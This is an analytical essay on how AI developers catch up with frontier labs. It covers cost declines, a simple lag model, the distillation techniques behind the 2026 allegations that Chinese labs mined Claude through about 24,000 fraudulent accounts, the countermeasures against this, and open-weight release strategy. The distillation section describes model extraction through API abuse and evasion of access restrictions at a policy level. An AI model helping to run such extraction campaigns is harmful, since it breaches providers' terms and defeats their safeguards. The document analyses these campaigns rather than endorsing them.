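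Leading labs now guard what they know. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential details before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently it believes that rivals could use its methods and don't yet have all of them.

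### The falling cost of a fixed level

Followers who learn nothing from the leader still benefit from waiting. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Epoch tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question.

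The cost falls fastest just after someone first reaches a level, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium. If so, some of the 13-fold fall comes from competition rather than better technology.

By other measures, prices have fallen much more slowly. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found that they roughly halved each year. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models use so many more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that differ just as widely, with prices falling about 3-fold a year for one mathematics test and 24-fold for another. Epoch's figure is more relevant to a follower, which wants the cheapest way to reach a level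 that someone else has already reached. A buyer who always wants the newest model saves much less.

These are all costs of running a model. They matter to developers, who run models constantly to generate data and do reinforcement learning, but a follower must also train a model. The LessWrong post on catch-up progress estimated how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it found the least compute anyone had used to reach each level by each date. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. Earlier research covering 2012 to 2023 had found only about 3-fold a year, but it left out everything after pretraining.

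The individual results ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so neither summary figure is precise. A commenter objected that the highest numbers depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with a lot of compute. Without those two models, the average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter also raised two more serious problems. Newer developers may train their models towards the tests, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. The commenter still accepted that 3-fold was too low. The post's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

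The post also distinguishes this catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. A follower's training compute can fall 20-fold a year partly because stronger models have generated its training data. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so the 20-fold figure does not describe how quickly the leader's algorithms improve.

### Access and performance

Cheaper AI helps the leader too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled both sides of this. Money i buys a quantity of computation f_h(i), which depends on hardware prices, and algorithms turn that computation into performance p:

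p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. For an image classifier with 93 percent accuracy, it fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more actors can afford to reach a given performance. The performance effect is that a given sum buys higher performance, so the actors with the most money can reach levels no one has reached before.

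Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds 10 points on some test. One lab, Alder, spends $1 billion on training and scores 90, while another, Birch, spends $100 million and scores 80. If training then becomes ten times more efficient for both labs and their spending stays the same, Birch scores 90 and Alder scores 100. Birch has matched Alder's earlier score but is still 10 points behind.

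How long Birch needs depends on the ratio of their spending, R, and the factor g by which the cost of a fixed level falls each year:

lag = ln R / ln g.

With a tenth of Alder's budget, Birch is 20 months behind if costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and 10 months behind if they fall 16-fold. To be only four months behind at the fourfold rate, Birch would have to spend about 63 percent of what Alder spent. Followers that are four months behind on much smaller budgets must therefore be benefiting from something besides the general fall in costs, and the 16-fold estimate probably includes some of that extra benefit.

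Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives evidence of the access effect: it reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), thought the threat from open models was smaller than it looks, because frontier companies' models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of capability.

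The model assumes that everyone gets the same efficiency gains. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to do better in practice, because they raise their spending faster and keep some discoveries to themselves. Followers benefit when a task has a performance ceiling. In reading handwritten digits, for example, the best systems passed 99 percent accuracy long ago, and further improvement is worth almost nothing. A leader that releases its weights also helps followers by letting them skip the cost of training.

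### When methods matter more than chips

In a December 2026 post that bears on the assumption of equal access, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

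Followers can learn a leader's methods from a published paper, but they can't get its chips that way. Suppose a leader has eight times a follower's effective compute because it has twice the computing power from chips and its algorithms are four times as efficient. A follower that learns the algorithms cuts the lead to a factor of two. If the leader instead had four times the computing power and algorithms that were twice as efficient, learning them would only cut the lead to a factor of four. The more that progress comes from algorithms, the more of the lead followers can close through leaks, departing researchers and technical reports.

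However, Kaplan's statement describes progress over time and doesn't imply that the leader's advantage on a given date is mainly algorithmic. If every laboratory quickly adopts each new method, algorithms could drive nearly all progress while chips account for nearly all of the difference between firms. The leader's algorithmic advantage over followers depends on how much of its method is still secret. People outside the leading companies don't know how much that is, although Anthropic's redactions suggest that it isn't trivial.

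The disclosure also makes a frontier training run look more feasible. At V3's efficiency, 10^26 operations would take roughly 96 million H800 hours. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips could do that in about 80 days if all of them were as fast as H800s and worked together equally well, which is optimistic for a mixed stock. But the disclosure covers only most Claude models. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may therefore have used more compute.

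Copied methods can also be worth less to a follower with fewer chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, the mixture-of-experts design makes a training run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. A developer limited to small runs would gain little from learning about the design, and might never have discovered it independently.

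Access to chips therefore still limits how much followers can do with what they learn. DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". China's own chips have not made up for the shortage. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Some banned chips still reach China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth there through Malaysia, about three times the value of DeepSeek's reported stock of chips.

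### A simple model of catching up

A small model shows how these influences combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let x be the gap between the leader's and the follower's capability, both measured in natural logarithms. The leader's log capability grows by a each year. The follower's own research adds b. Spillovers, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader, close a share s of the gap per year, so s is the catch-up rate. The follower's total growth is b + sx, and the gap changes at the rate

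dx/dt = a − (b + sx) = a − b − sx.

When the gap is large, the follower has a lot to learn and gains on the leader. When it is small, there is little left to copy and the leader pulls away. The gap settles where the two balance, at dx/dt = 0:

gap = (a − b)/s.

Dividing the gap by the leader's growth rate a gives the lag in years:

lag = (a − b)/(sa).

With a = 2, b = 1 and s = 1.5, the gap is 0.67 and the lag is four months. The gap is in logarithms, so the leader is ahead by a factor of about two.

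| Case | a | b | s | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 4 months |
| Spillovers halve | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 8 months |
| The follower's own research improves | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 months |
| The follower does no research | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 8 months |

The balance is stable, and any departure from it halves every ln 2/s years, or about five and a half months in the baseline. A newcomer that starts two years behind, with a gap of 4, would have a gap of 0.83 two years later and be five months behind. This probably overstates how fast newcomers catch up, because in the model a follower absorbs the same share of the gap however large it is. A real follower might lack the chips or engineers to use most of what it could learn.

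The baseline values were chosen to reproduce the four-month average lag in general ability, so the match is not evidence for the model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open models six to seven months behind in hacking. Matching that lag with the same a and b would require s to be between about 0.85 and 1.

A measured lag also doesn't show how much a follower depends on the leader. In the baseline, the follower is four months behind and gets half of its growth from its own research. A pure imitator with b = 0 and s = 3 would have the same lag, and so would a strong research laboratory with b = 1.5 and s = 0.75, which gets three quarters of its growth from its own research.

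## How much of the catching up is distillation?

Measured lags do not show how much followers owe to distillation, and people who have judged it on other evidence disagree. In February 2026, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation was not a crucial factor in how well Chinese companies refine their models. In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, wrote that it forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reported.

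### How a student learns from a teacher

People use "distillation" for several techniques, which need different things from the stronger model, or teacher. The original version comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. It trains the weaker model, or student, to match all of the teacher's output probabilities instead of only its top answer. Suppose both models are reading handwritten digits. The teacher gives each possible answer i a score vᵢ, and the student gives it a score zᵢ. A temperature T controls how sharply the scores favour the top answer when they become probabilities:

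pᵢ = e^(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ/T) for the teacher, and qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T) for the student.

Training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log q*_c.

The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² keeps that term's influence steady when T changes. In the second term, q*_c is the probability the student gives the correct answer c at temperature 1, and λ is a weight, usually small.

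For example, a teacher given an image of a 2 might score "2" at 5, "3" at 3 and "7" at 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 88, 12 and 0.6 percent. At T = 2 they are 69, 25 and 6 percent, which gives the student a clearer signal that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, information that the label "2" alone doesn't contain.

A language model produces such a set of probabilities for every token it writes. As Interconnects points out, companies' APIs do not reveal enough of these probabilities for this method to work, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute all of them.

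What people now call distillation is usually simpler. A developer sends the teacher a prompt x, collects its answer y₁, y₂, … and trains the student to predict that answer one token at a time, with the loss

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This is supervised fine-tuning, and it needs only the teacher's text. The answer may come with a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers. Datasets listed in RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* show how much longer training examples have become. Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 (2025), a reasoning dataset, had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or over 8,000 per prompt.

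A teacher can also grade the student's work in reinforcement learning, where the student attempts a task many times and needs a score for each attempt. A short program can check a sum, but *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that it takes a very capable model to judge whether a student has moved a whole codebase to another programming language with every feature intact. The legal research group LawAI counts such grading as distillation too, although the student learns from its own attempts and never sees the teacher's.

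| Method | What the teacher must supply | Does it work through an API? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The probability of every possible next token | No |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Finished answers | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | The full working | Only if the model reveals it |
| Grading the student's attempts | Scores or verdicts | Yes, but at high cost |

All four work with an open-weight teacher.

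### What the student gains and misses

Early attempts at distillation had little success. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) tested open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models barely improved on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Increasing the imitation data to 150 million tokens hardly helped a 13-billion-parameter model. The models learned ChatGPT's style but little of its ability, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily.

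In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1, including its reasoning traces. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the fine-tuned models with R1.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
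| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on the easier mathematics test but scored only nine points above chance on the four-choice science questions. Epoch AI found that matching the distilled models' science scores without distillation would take several times as much pretraining compute, and matching their MATH scores would take hundreds of times as much or more. Distillation needed only about 4 billion tokens. Besides training on R1's written reasoning, these students started from stronger base models than those of 2023, which probably also helped.

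Distillation saves less compute across a broad range of abilities, and the savings are harder to measure. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch guesses that distillation lets a lab approach broad frontier ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks they target than on other tasks. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, are often weak at recalling facts.

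Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes fine-tuning on even a good set of traces as the beginning of a "long, strenuous process" in which the developer filters more data and then runs extensive reinforcement learning. He expects the teacher to help most when a lab enters a field new to it, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. He reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers working on Olmo and OpenThoughts had trouble updating their recipes to use stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model worked better.

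Reinforcement learning can even begin without a teacher. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) says that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 from a pretrained model with reinforcement learning alone. This version was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly, but it learned to reason. According to Beren, developers find it harder to build varied training tasks and reliable checks than to get a model's first correct attempts. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models.

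### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 appeared. It repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the US House committee on China, describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around its access restrictions. *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters story carried by The News, reported that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

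Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June the company told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 more such accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from another Washington policy group, collects these figures.

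| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |

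Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same activity. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

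Outsiders can't check any of this evidence, and SCSP labels the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anyone can see, however, that some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to fine-tuning on Claude's reasoning, but Claude's writing is also common online, so a model could pick up the habit without a distillation campaign.

The three firms that Anthropic accused in February had not replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba denied a separate allegation about its chip supply, according to SCSP. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American companies have recast as theft. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers in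 a joint letter in July to keep ordinary distillation separate from unauthorised access to data. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

Toner (2026) told the Senate that the American companies allege a breach of contract, because their terms forbid using outputs to train competing models. Proof of a breach would not establish how much the accused firms gained from distillation.

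The security agencies' September advisory makes bolder claims about the gains. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the advisory names Z.ai and StepFun as well as the other four firms, and alleges that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights about seven weeks after Fable 5 came out. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a lab can collect data and add it to fine-tuning in that time, but Moonshot could hardly have redone the earlier and larger stages of training.

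### The dispute over its weight

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese labs are close behind because of their talent and two workarounds: distillation, and access to American chips through smuggling and overseas data centres. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed off both. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of chip access, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

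CNAS argues that capable companies in a fierce market have put great effort into distillation, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it were not worthwhile. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe their industry as reliant on shortcuts, and the small size of China's market for expert-written training data. The companies' effort shows that distillation is worth its cost, but that cost is small compared with a large cluster of chips, so even a modest benefit would justify it.

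The quantity of data is a better guide, though the answer differs by firm. In Interconnects, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he expects DeepSeek's use to have had a negligible effect. CNAS divides the total among the three firms and gets far more than the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning data, but DeepSeek made under 1 percent of the exchanges. On Lambert's assumption, it collected 1.5 to 4 billion tokens. That is still about as much as it takes to distil R1 into a smaller model, so the token count alone doesn't show that the effect was negligible. However, DeepSeek spread those exchanges over several purposes, and it may have drawn on other companies' models too.

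Two comparisons are evidence against distillation being the main cause of the catching up. MiniMax had about 87 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did, yet all three firms accused in February had models in the top 15 on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. SCSP's chart of American and Chinese scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index shows the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The security agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024, and most of the narrowing had happened by then. Neither comparison is conclusive, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and the leaders may have sped up in 2025. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation" and credits Chinese labs with real engineering gains.

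Lambert attributes the catching up to several causes. He says Chinese labs have strong reinforcement learning systems and similar access to talent, are slightly more efficient because they have to be, and approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look closer than they are. Distillation is partly a substitute for chips, since an API lets these labs buy the results of computation they cannot run themselves. He expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also cites analysts who point to efficiency as well as distillation.

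Epoch AI gives somewhat more weight to distillation. It considered three ways that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up: inventing better methods, copying published ones, or training on the leaders' outputs. It found the third most convincing, since better methods tend to come from labs with plenty of compute for experiments, and leaders can copy published methods too. But Epoch regards compute as the main factor and doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage. *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast with JS Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, discusses the same question. The two written positions are closer to each other than to the security agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy.

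### What would settle it

The cleanest test would be to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that a full-scale version would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the starting model, the developer's other data or the complete set of distilled outputs. Smaller experiments are feasible, and would be most useful if they included reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning, because the main disagreement is over whether the advantage from distillation survives that stage. If the model trained without distilled data soon caught up, Beren and Lambert would be right.

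Test scores alone can't establish how much of the catching up is distillation. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science and worse on abstract puzzles, as one would expect if coding and science are easier to distil. But CNAS notes that labs with few chips would also produce this pattern if they concentrated on the abilities that customers pay for.

A firm that learns a lot from the frontier should need fewer experiments and be able to use a larger share of its compute for final training runs. Epoch AI checked this when MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending before going public. MiniMax did devote a larger share to final runs, as expected, but Z.ai did not. A larger share could be evidence that a firm learns a lot from the frontier, but it wouldn't show that the firm does so through distillation, because firms also learn from papers and former employees.

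The American companies may already have the most informative data, because they know when they blocked each firm's accounts. If a blocked firm's next models fell behind those of rivals that had never relied on the same teacher model, particularly in the skills the firm had been targeting, that would be direct evidence that it had depended on distillation.

### Have countermeasures slowed followers?

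Companies have made distillation harder in several ways. Some hide their models' reasoning, which removes the most useful training material. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning traces to users, probably for this reason, according to Lambert. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, has tightened its checks on the kinds of account most open to abuse, and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful as training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information about suspected campaigns. A company can go further by limiting a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which prevents anyone else from querying the model to distil it.

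There is little sign so far that these measures have slowed anyone. Anthropic announced its new defences in February, but the campaign it attributes to Alibaba ran from 22 April to 5 June and involved more exchanges in those 45 days than the three earlier campaigns combined. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in the autumn, had the shortest lag of the open-weight models that Raschka measured, though Moonshot could have gathered its training data long before then.

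Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos Preview offer slightly better evidence. Open models are further behind in hacking, where Mythos Preview stood out, than in general ability. But Britain's AI Security Institute had already measured hacking lags at least as long among models from 2025, so followers were slow in hacking before the restrictions.

Open weights also weaken all of these measures. CNAS points out that once one follower has distilled a skill into its own model and published the weights, other developers can freely distil from that model instead. The open model usually shows its reasoning, and no company can block these developers by closing their accounts. Some distillation also runs from Chinese models to American ones. According to Interconnects, Nvidia built its Nemotron models largely by distilling Chinese open-weight models.

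### If distillation stopped

Suppose distillation supplies half of the catch-up rate and then ends, while everything else stays the same. In the simple model of catching up, the lag is inversely proportional to that rate, so a four-month lag would settle at eight months.

Distillation plausibly accounts for half of the catching up, though that estimate is generous. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation makes that compute go three times as far, the follower's effective disadvantage falls from 10-fold to 3.3-fold. If lag is proportional to the logarithm of the disadvantage, as it is when costs fall at a steady rate, this removes 48 percent of the lag. Without distillation, a four-month lag would then become 7.6 months. A twofold saving would remove only 30 percent of the lag, and Epoch's estimate of a "several-fold" saving is a weak guess from patchy data.

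The lag would also take time to grow, because the follower keeps what it has already learned. The table uses the baseline values from the previous section, where the follower's own research lets it grow at half the leader's rate.

| Share of the catch-up rate lost | Lag after one year | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 4.9 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 6.1 months | 8 months |
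| 75% | 7.8 months | 16 months |

Even if the follower stopped learning from the leader altogether, its lag after a year would be only ten months. A ban on distillation imposed during takeoff might therefore have little time to work.

Ending distillation would not be enough to produce Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months. The follower's lag would settle at 12 months if the catch-up rate halved and a chip crackdown also halved the growth from the follower's own research, but it would be only about ten months after two years. For the lag to reach 24 months in the long run, the catch-up rate would have to fall by three quarters.

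All of this assumes that followers don't adapt, and they probably would. Beren thinks China has plenty of experts who could write training data, and suspects that labs distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier than managing people. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the technology investor Kevin Xu predicts a "temporary setback" that would hurt independent labs most, since the big technology companies have their own data. Xu has also suggested that letting some distillation continue might benefit the leaders, because labs that depend on it never learn the techniques they would need to overtake them. In the model, if a follower responded to losing distillation by increasing the growth from its own research from half to three quarters of the leader's rate, its lag would settle back at four months.

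## Will followers keep releasing their best models?

A follower that has caught up still has to decide whether to publish its weights, and Chinese companies made different choices in the second half of 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai published their best models. Alibaba published one flagship in August but kept its successor closed in November. Publishing lets rivals use a model that was expensive to train, so a company needs to benefit from publishing in some other way.

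### What a company gains by publishing

*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an essay from the software analyst firm RedMonk, calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Followers mostly use the tactic to win users. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* says open release let Chinese models catch up in adoption while still trailing in ability, because customers could get about 90 percent of an American model's capability at a fraction of the cost. *Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which bring further adoption. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

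RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the summer of 2026. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch to a cheaper model, so this probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market.

Open weights also help a company sell to foreigners who don't trust it with their data. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, and Thomson Reuters retrained a Qwen model that it runs on its own infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Neither could do this with a model that only Alibaba hosts. Customers of closed American models risk losing access to them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable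 and Mythos models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government relented, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

Other companies publish weights because they sell something that people use with a model. If models become cheap, demand for chips and cloud computing rises, and rivals whose main product is a model lose pricing power. Lambert lists this wish to "commoditize their complements" among the reasons big companies support open models. Nvidia can recover the cost of its Nemotron models by selling more chips, and IBM can recover the cost of its own through consulting.

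Amazon adopted this approach after first rejecting it. In late 2025 Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, said of open models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." In December 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Customers can run the model anywhere, but Amazon can still sell them faster service on its own chips. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that those chips run a preview version at 2,200 tokens per second, over five times the speed of Amazon's standard service.

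Open release may also help companies recruit, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Lambert says he began building open models partly because they offered a "differentiated career path" to someone outside the leading labs.

Chinese companies also have their government's encouragement. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that China's State Council had directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State funds and subsidised compute help developers bear heavy losses. The committees believe the aim is to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and they quote researchers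 at a state academy who described the approach similarly. The quotation is better evidence of how some Chinese strategists think than of why any particular company releases its models.

### Why a company might stop

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can host the model and undercut the developer, which paid for the training. Some developers have responded with stricter licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the permissive MIT licence, but two months later its licence for GLM-5.3 required a security review for companies above a $10 billion threshold. MiniMax and Meta have adopted $20 million thresholds like the one Moonshot set for Kimi K3. These terms let developers recover some revenue from large users without affecting researchers and small firms.

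RedMonk expects investors to increasingly question start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot about the economics of giving weights away. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which can charge for exclusive access, have yet to show that they can earn enough to justify their valuations.

Fear of misuse is another reason to close a model. It led Z.ai to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights, but not to keep them closed. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills. That should have made the weights safer to publish, so commercial motives seem the more likely reason for keeping them closed.

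The Chinese government could also restrict what Chinese labs release. The Straits Times' story, also from Reuters, reports that the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including open ones. Officials had not settled the scope of any limits, and Reuters' sources could not say whether they would ever take effect. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay private or within China.

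Alibaba and Z.ai, two of the three companies at the talks, both published flagship weights afterwards, in August. So far, this doesn't support Hsu's conclusion from the talks, in *China’s AI Has Winning Formula, America Don’t Panic*, that China's generosity "was always temporary".

### The record to December 2026

| Developer | Model | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | August 2025 | Published |
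| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Published |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Published |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Published |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Closed |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Published |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Published in November |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |
| Amazon | Ergo | December 2026 | Published |

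Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed was a return to its usual practice of publishing smaller models and selling access to the largest. The exception was Qwen3.8-Max, the first model in the Max line with public weights, according to a Korean developers' forum, in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Stan therefore overstates the change by contrasting Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships as though their weights had been open. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that the company has promised smaller open versions of Qwen4 soon.

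Meta has moved further from its earlier practice. For years it released the weights of its Llama models, except for Behemoth, the largest. In the spring of 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and described it as "not suitable for open sourcing". In October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats as a change of heart. But Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta by then had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary.

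The idea that companies publish models to sell something else doesn't fit this record very well. Alibaba has a large cloud business and closed its flagship, whereas Moonshot mainly sells its models and published both of its own. This may be because an exclusive model draws customers to Alibaba's cloud, while a start-up without a worldwide sales network needs other companies to spread its model. If so, Moonshot's reason for publishing will weaken as it becomes better known.

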